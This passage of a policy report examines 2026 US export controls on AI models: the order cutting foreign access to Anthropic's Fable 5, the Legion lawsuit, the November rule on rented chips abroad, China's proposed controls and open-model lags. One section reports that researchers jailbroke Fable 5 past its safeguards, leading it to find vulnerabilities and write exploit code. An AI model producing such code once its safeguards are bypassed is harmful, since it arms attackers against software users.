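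Inside the United States, the order depended on the deemed export rule. That rule requires a release, and the Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that answering a question releases anything about the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

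Commerce could argue that distillation makes access to a model as good as a copy. The essay responds that if the possibility of slow and difficult reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release. Commerce's argument would also rest on a weak factual premise, because distillation does not reproduce a whole model.

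Commerce would also have had trouble with the exemption for published software. If giving someone access to Fable 5 amounts to releasing it, Anthropic had already released it to the public on June 9. The essay describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic. Commerce could have answered that Anthropic charged for the model and restricted what customers did with it.

#### Whether a rule about certain countries can support a worldwide ban

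Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls the requirement's worldwide reach unprecedented. Canada is not among the countries that section 744.22 targets, and Lutnick did not explain how a Canadian lawyer's use of Fable 5 would help Chinese or Russian spies.

If the government was worried about diversion to China, citizenship was a poor test, because an American account is just as easy to lend or resell as a foreign one, and the order left Anthropic free to serve Americans. The government's likely defense is that anyone can open an account and pass on the answers, so the risk exists everywhere. That argument has some merit, since many Chinese buyers were using accounts in other countries.

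Commerce may have hoped that each legal ground would make up for the other's limits. Section 4817 is not tied to a list of countries, and Section 744.22 provides a quick procedure for instructing one company. But Section 4817 requires interagency review and public notice, and on June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process. They also asked what evidence he had of a risk from military intelligence, and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

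Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the process for license applications. That is a reasonable defense of a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip the separate process in section 4817.

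Enforcing ECCN 4E091 would not have helped Commerce much, because that entry did not restrict API access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have published a temporary entry in 0Y521, its category for items it has not yet classified. Other developers would then have known which abilities worried the government.

The published arguments seem to support the order most strongly for foreign employees with access to the weights, and least for ordinary foreign customers, who were the great majority of the people affected.

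### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

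Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. The first argument was more promising because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore usually has to show that the agency acted outside its powers, not merely that it decided badly.

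Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but it was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly. As a software company with other models to choose from, it might have survived a few weeks on Opus 4.8. Still, its case shows how an order about foreigners could disrupt an American business.

Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. No judge had decided whether remote use of a model is an export, so the government could make the same claim again. Neither Lutnick's letters nor any rule based on them appeared in the Federal Register.

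### What prompted the order

Everyone agrees that a reported jailbreak played a part. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

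Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Administration officials told Axios that the company had not responded seriously.

Anthropic called the findings minor. It said every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 protected very little, because a Chinese hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported. Officials may have been thinking about what the next jailbreak would let people do.

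Some of the other evidence supporting Anthropic also came from the company or people close to it. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The group included people at Nvidia, a Glasswing member, but its members were also well placed to judge the findings.

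Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not give the results.

#### Reported links to China

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* advises readers to treat the claim as reported but unconfirmed. That seems right, because the claim comes from one outlet's anonymous sources and no official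 has publicly supported it.

A dispute about SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, is better documented. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos in early June. The White House worried about the carrier's alleged ties to China and asked Anthropic to revoke its access, which Anthropic did at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by Wired. SK Telecom's own business in China had only seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. Officials were more concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in China's semiconductor industry.

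Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarizes a fuller account from the Washington Post's sources. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations. Anthropic then told officials that it had given access to about 50 more, and officials began to consider export controls during the several days it took to name them. Tom's Hardware puts the number of organizations added in early June at about 150, so the details are uncertain.

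Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Wired, the SK Telecom dispute came first and Amazon's warning added to officials' concerns. This would help explain why officials reacted so strongly to a fairly modest jailbreak, since they would already have doubted Anthropic's judgment about whom to trust. It would also explain why Lutnick's order covered foreigners in friendly countries. But the sources are unnamed, and many are probably officials with a decision to defend.

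#### The charge of political motive

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early 2026. It refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. When Lutnick's order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this led some people to speculate that officials were singling Anthropic out.

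Other facts count against revenge as the main explanation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, officials settled the dispute in under three weeks, and OpenAI, which had no such feud, also had to limit its next model. The feud may still have made officials less willing to give Anthropic time to fix the problem. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties, though Sacks says Anthropic had turned down a request first.

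### Allies and the off switch

Many of America's allies lost access to the models along with its rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating them when Anthropic shut them down, so the order interrupted safety work that would also have been useful to Washington.

President Macron of France raised the issue at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that were building on American AI and the companies that sold it. Macron had an interest in saying so, because France is home to Mistral, the best-known European AI developer. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, since a French bank deciding whether to build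 its customer service on Claude now had to plan for suddenly losing access.

Some European lawmakers, including members of the European Parliament, called Washington's power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for AI that Europe controls. European officials and other allies told Semafor that their new dependence on decisions in Washington frustrated them. The June 26 exemption did not help them, because the approved companies and agencies were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

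Allies had few good alternatives. The National Law Review cites one count in which all 50 top-ranked models came from the United States or China. Many national AI projects start from an American or Chinese open-weight model. A government wanting to avoid an American shutdown could download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then switch the model off, but the government would rely on a Chinese company for better versions.

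### Choosing the first users of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick exempted the trusted partners for Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of partners. Press reports, including *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Star, say the government approved these customers one by one. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending officials a list to waiting for their permission.

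OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request had no published legal basis, and it limited access for American customers as well as foreign ones.

In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was starting to decide which companies could use new frontier models early (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future early releases. A source expected the approvals to go through Gold Eagle, a program the White House had just launched to bring companies and officials together to find and fix security flaws.

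A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, that companies take part in testing voluntarily, and that the timing and scope of a release are entirely up to them. That may accurately describe the law, but Kessler had told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days would have thought carefully before refusing a request.

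Anthropic already refused service to Chinese-controlled companies everywhere, so a government list of early-access customers could take little away from them. OpenAI, however, sold to some of these companies in Singapore. If the government helped choose OpenAI's first customers for new models, it could keep these companies from the models without passing any rule about China.

Delays could also help Chinese developers. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the longer American companies lacked a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up, according to Hiru News. In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic a month earlier, wrote that the rest of the world would not follow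 American rules "if we bog ourselves down". Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before June 12, so its release is weak evidence of how much harm the 18-day shutdown did.

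## New rules on rented chips and the law as it stands, August to December 2026

When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026, nobody had settled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export. The department's next major AI export rule, in force since November 19, mostly does not address that question. The rule limits how much computing power data centers outside the United States may rent to Chinese companies. It also removes ECCN 4E091, the only export control written for the weights of closed models.

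On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 chip controls on companies headquartered in China also apply to their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). But these companies could apparently still rent the same chips from someone else's data center in a third country. The National Law Review (2026) links this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the new rule is meant to close the gap. The rule uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

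### Section 744.24

The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies to sellers of chips and servers, and to whoever controls the hardware afterwards. For example, a manufacturer that wants to ship Nvidia servers to a data center in Norway needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case.

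BIS expects the seller to obtain the data center's checks on its customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows. The data center's duties continue after delivery. If the Norwegian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Tencent, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale notes that American operators of foreign data centers are not exempt from this.

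The test for customers resembles the one Anthropic adopted in 2025. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which BIS calls group D:5. That group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore software firm whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou is covered, but the Beijing office of a German bank is not. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader test that includes any company located in these countries or controlled from them. This description may come from BIS's screening instructions, in which BIS tells sellers to find out about direct and indirect control as well as ownership.

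BIS exempted computing power that a customer uses only for recommendation systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption suggests that the rule covers running a finished model as well as training one, because a shop's recommendation software mostly runs a finished model. Chips that a Chinese company rents to run an open-weight chatbot would therefore count toward the threshold.

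Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop providing it or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. BIS is taking public comments until January 19.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A supplier therefore needs a license to ship these chips to a Malaysian-owned data center even if the data center has no Chinese customers.

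### How many chips make 12 million

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. BIS takes the manufacturer's peak rate, in trillions of calculations a second, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition separately:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

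12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A data center can therefore give Chinese companies access to at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. TechCrunch rounded this to about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are allowed, since 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit, according to the National Law Review. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export 26.9 million TPP to each customer every year without a license, more than twice the threshold.

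DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, the export version of the H100. At the same speed, 757 H100s would need about five months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 140 times as much computing as V3's main training run, so the same chips would need more than 50 years to train it. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train a model that was good two years ago, but far too few to train a frontier model.

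The limit applies to all the covered customers of a data center together, and across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one. It doesn't cap the total that one customer can rent from unconnected data centers. Under the wording of section 744.24, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from one provider and 700 from another, unconnected provider. This would help little with a single large training run, which needs all the chips to exchange data constantly, but it would work much better for running copies of a finished model.

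### Whether API answers count as computing power

If a model's answers count as computing power, BIS has put some sales of closed models under export control without listing the models. The question matters in practice to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which have all sold to some Chinese-owned companies.

Section 744.24 covers a data center that provides "access to" more than 12 million TPP "to or for" the listed companies. In the ordinary sense of the words, someone who rents 1,000 chips has access to computing power, because they decide what to run on the chips. Someone who buys answers from GPT-6 does not, because they decide only what to ask, and OpenAI decides which model and which chips handle the request.

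The section also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. The EAR controls exports and transfers within foreign countries, and as the National Law Review points out, a chip in an American data center hasn't been exported. Under this section, OpenAI could answer every request from a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore using chips in Texas without a license, and a Chinese company could also rent those chips itself without one.

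The word "for" creates the doubt. BIS says in the preamble, the explanation printed before the regulation, that a data center also provides access "for" a Chinese company when it serves another customer that trains models for that company or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes this passage and warns that it means more checks on customers. Jones Day goes further and tells clients that a license is required when someone uses remote access to train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.

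Suppose OpenAI rents servers in the Norwegian data center and uses them to answer requests from Tencent's subsidiary. OpenAI is an American customer, but it is arguably providing a model to a Chinese company, so the data center might need a license. That depends on whether "providing" a model means only handing over a copy or also includes using it to answer requests. If Google answered the same requests from a data center it owned, there would be no customer between the data center and Tencent's subsidiary, and the preamble's example would fit less well.

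There are good reasons to prefer the narrower meaning. According to the law firm Fenwick, BIS's conditions for selling certain chips to China required assurances that recipients would not give prohibited users "remote access to an algorithm trained on the product". BIS therefore had a clear phrase for remote use of a model but did not use it in the preamble passage. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote services without entirely overturning it.

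Even on the broader meaning, it is unclear how to count the computing power behind an API. Anthropic said that Alibaba's covert use of Claude peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, that would be about 69,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s produced about 14,800 tokens a second with its own large models. At that speed, five servers, or 40 chips, could have generated all of Claude's answers. Claude may need many more chips per token, and reading long prompts also takes computing power, but even ten times as many chips would be only 400. Very few API customers could reach the threshold of 758 H100s if BIS counts only the capacity their requests use, but a large provider could cross it with its first Chinese customer if BIS counts every chip that might handle those requests.

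On the best reading, the rule still does not cover ordinary API sales. But a company that serves Chinese-owned customers from data centers abroad takes a legal risk. It can avoid most of that risk by serving them from the United States, and the customers would get the same answers as before.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

WilmerHale reads the new rule as a significant exception to BIS's 2009 advice that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR, and doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose the whole rule.

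BIS's best defense is that it regulates the chip and how people use it. It has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the buyer intends to use them for a forbidden purpose, and the EAR already treats a change in the use of an exported item as a transfer. A condition that a chip in Norway may not serve Chinese companies is fairly consistent with those rules. Commerce's June order against Anthropic needed a bolder legal theory, because it applied even if nobody transferred hardware or a file.

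The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, because a data center that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024 isn't exporting anything or changing how the chips are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition the operator would break by continuing to rent them out.

BIS's 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review treats this interpretation as a retroactive ban on a business that many companies thought was legal.

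BIS's earlier conduct makes the claim hard to accept. When it published the 2023 rule, it asked for comments on whether to restrict cloud providers, which it would have had little reason to do if the rule already restricted them. In May 2025, it described renting out computing power to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS would have had little reason to treat every such arrangement as a warning sign if many were already illegal. A company that disagrees with BIS still has to decide whether to report itself or risk a penalty, and the export control statute limits its chances in court.

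In its announcement, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Being written elsewhere doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it.

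#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require licenses when foreign persons of concern use a controlled item over a network, as it can when someone ships them the item. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

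Opponents of the November rule can cite BIS's earlier support for the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, but an agency may also ask for a law to strengthen a power it believes it already has.

Supporters describe the bill as covering "technologies, including AI chips", so it might apply to more than rented hardware. If a closed model's weights count as an item under the EAR, using the model through an API could count as remote access to that item. The bill might then give BIS a firmer basis for an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

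Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress often adds export control measures to the annual defense authorization act, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that act's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in November.

### Removing the control on weights

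The November rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and deletes ECCN 4E091, along with the provision that extended American control to some weights trained abroad. Little changed in practice, because the government had promised in May 2025 not to enforce either.

On paper, however, a developer can now send the weights of an ordinary closed model to a company in Shanghai without a license. The developer would still need one if, for instance, the company were on the Entity List or planned a forbidden military use. BIS can also stop a transfer with an is-informed letter, as it did in June, but only if it learns of the transfer in time.

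American export law is therefore now stricter about 758 rented chips than about a private copy of a frontier model, even though a provider can take back the chips but not the model. This is less dangerous than it sounds because, for commercial reasons, no leading closed developer offers its best weights to Chinese companies. But that does not protect weights stored in a foreign data center with poor security. BIS's old exception for American and allied companies included storage conditions, but the November rule removed that exception too.

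The deletion also removed the formula that counted another model's answers toward a new model's computing total, one of the few parts of the export rules that dealt with distillation. The deletion came ten weeks after the security agencies' advisory on distillation.

### China's proposed controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the controls would apply when a company deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, website, app or online software service.

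For example, Alibaba might need a license from Beijing to install a model with restricted technology on a bank's servers in Jakarta, but it would not need one to answer the bank's questions through an API. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and that technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. It also proposed simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad.

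The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and modifying malicious software on their own. China also has a commercial reason to exempt APIs, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are gaining customers abroad. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, so the API exemption may not be permanent. The consultation closed on November 15, but exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day of the proposal.

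China's proposal resembles the approach the United States took in January 2025 and formally abandoned in November 2026. In both, the government controls the transfer of a model but not its remote use. Since January 2025, Washington has also treated two other things as exports or transfers that need a license: a foreigner's use of Fable 5, for 18 days in June, and now a change in who uses an American chip abroad. If Anthropic gave the Jakarta bank a copy of Claude, the weights would ordinarily need no American license, but any new Nvidia chips used to run it in an Indonesian data center would need one.

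The American rule may also limit exports of Chinese AI that Beijing allows. For example, Beijing would let Alibaba sell API access to customers across Southeast Asia. But if Alibaba serves them with more than 757 rented H100s in a Singapore data center, the American rule applies, because Alibaba is the company using the chips.

### Who decided access to the newest models

The available evidence suggests that developers, not the government, decided which foreigners could use the main American models released after August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 9to5Mac reported. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, followed by paying ChatGPT users and API customers. OpenAI had given the model the highest cyber risk rating in its own safety framework, and it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small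 group of testers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, also with restricted initial access, according to Business Today.

There is no public record of a license requirement for any of the three models. But this doesn't rule out a private request like the one OpenAI received before GPT-5.6.

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Reuters mentions no agreement on access to each other's models in its account of these efforts. The July talks in Chengdu on distillation had come closer to that subject.

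### Five cases at three dates

The table compares how the companies' terms and American law treated five kinds of customer. "License needed" means that the supplier, whether a developer, chip seller or data center, must apply for a license. The cells on American law leave out sanctions, the Entity List and forbidden military uses, which can change the result at any date. For June 15, the first four rows concern Fable 5, which Anthropic had switched off for everyone three days earlier. The terms in the last row are the data center's.

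| Case | End of 2023 | June 15, 2026 (for Fable 5) | December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Shanghai using an API | **Terms:** OpenAI and Anthropic refused; Microsoft accepted some businesses. **Law:** no license needed. | **Terms:** Anthropic refused. **Law:** license needed. | **Terms:** OpenAI and Anthropic refuse. **Law:** no license needed for ordinary use. |
| A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore using an API | **Terms:** allowed, because the country lists went by location. **Law:** no license needed. | **Terms:** Anthropic refused because of ownership. **Law:** license needed. | **Terms:** Anthropic refuses; OpenAI and Google accept some firms. **Law:** no license needed for answers from American data centers; probably none for answers from abroad, but BIS's wording leaves doubt. |
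| A Chinese national using a model in California | **Terms:** allowed. **Law:** no license needed. | **Terms:** nationality was no bar. **Law:** license needed, except for permanent residents. | **Terms:** nationality is no bar. **Law:** no license needed. |
| A Chinese firm receiving closed weights | **Terms:** leading closed developers did not offer them. **Law:** no license needed. | **Terms:** Anthropic did not offer them. **Law:** license needed. | **Terms:** leading closed developers do not offer them. **Law:** no license needed, since 4E091 is gone. |
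| A Chinese firm renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | **Terms:** up to the data center. **Law:** lawyers generally thought no license was needed; BIS now disagrees if the firm was the main user. | **Terms:** up to the data center. **Law:** as in 2023, with a warning to providers about training models for Chinese firms; the Fable 5 order did not cover chips. | **Terms:** up to the data center. **Law:** license needed for a new service; an existing one has until February 17, 2027, unless BIS's reading of the 2023 rule already covered it. |

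## Should governments limit foreign access to closed models?

By December 2026, American law limited the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad but mostly did not restrict ordinary sales of models' answers. Supporters of restricting those sales too think that the answers help America's rivals and that some of the harm is permanent. Opponents expect foreigners who lose access to an American model to download a Chinese one that works nearly as well and that nobody can monitor or switch off. Which side is right depends largely on how good the downloadable models are and how quickly they catch up with closed ones.

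### The case for restraint

Hoefer takes no side but gives a good account of the argument for acting early. A government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is dangerous may act too late. This assumes that selling access spreads the capability, which is only partly true. A customer who loses access keeps only the answers he already has, though those might include a working attack on a hospital's software or a large set of training data for a rival model. The argument therefore supports strict limits on a few kinds of answers much better than it supports a ban on all foreign use.

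Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of protecting America's lead. In a September 2026 essay, he called for the industry to slow down. He also argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead. If Chinese laboratories use American models to catch up, selling them access shrinks that lead and leaves American companies less room to slow down.

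Amodei's company has a commercial interest in this, but a more serious problem is that his argument sets no limit on how large a lead the United States should seek. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Without such a limit, the argument can justify any measure that slows China, whatever its drawbacks. The argument also depends on how much access helps Chinese developers. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports punishing Chinese laboratories for fraud but expects that ending their distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

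Refusing to sell a Chinese company Nvidia chips while selling it answers computed on them also looks inconsistent. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, has called for keeping the most advanced models from Chinese companies everywhere, which would remove the inconsistency. In one way an answer is worth more than a chip, because the buyer benefits from a training run it couldn't have carried out itself. But a laboratory with its own chips can train and run whatever it chooses, whereas an OpenAI customer depends on a company that can read its questions and refuse to answer more.

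Whether selling Chinese customers access to American models conflicts with the chip controls depends on what the controls are for. If the US government wants to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, it loses little when one of them uses Gemini to translate contracts. If it wants to deny advanced AI to Chinese industry and the Chinese army, selling access to the models defeats the purpose. BIS has given both kinds of reason.

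### How far behind the alternatives are

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap by treating models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the test results, using this formula for the probability that a model solves a task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then converts ability into points, so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

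CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind. The gap was larger on the CAISI tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, against 78% for GPT-5.5. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%.

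Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident, because its questions and answers circulate on the web. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the essay, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

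Other testers got different results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model released in June performs like an American model from December 2025 overall, and like one from February 2026 on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each new open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

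| Who measured it | Published | Models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | An index of many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The same five subjects; hacking alone | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
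| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | An index of many tests, kept to one old version | 64 days |

Epoch AI's May figure is for open-weight models from any country, but the best ones were mostly Chinese.

How far Chinese models trail American ones can depend on the test. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at building the visible parts of websites, which shook American officials who had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. With their safeguards off, the American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On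 a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Estimates from the autumn disagree about how far Chinese models lag. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a mixed set of puzzles and tasks, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American models' answers. This projection is hard to reconcile with Raschka's 64 days. Tom's Hardware used a newer version of a similar index, with added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

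All these lags are also measured from an open model back to the older closed model it matches, not to the best closed model of the day. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that in June GLM-5.2 matched a model 3.4 months older on one index with a score of 51, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. The dates also leave out restricted models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepts a lag of four to seven months only if one counts from public release and ignores Anthropic's Mythos class, which selected partners had been using since April.

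### What denying a model buys

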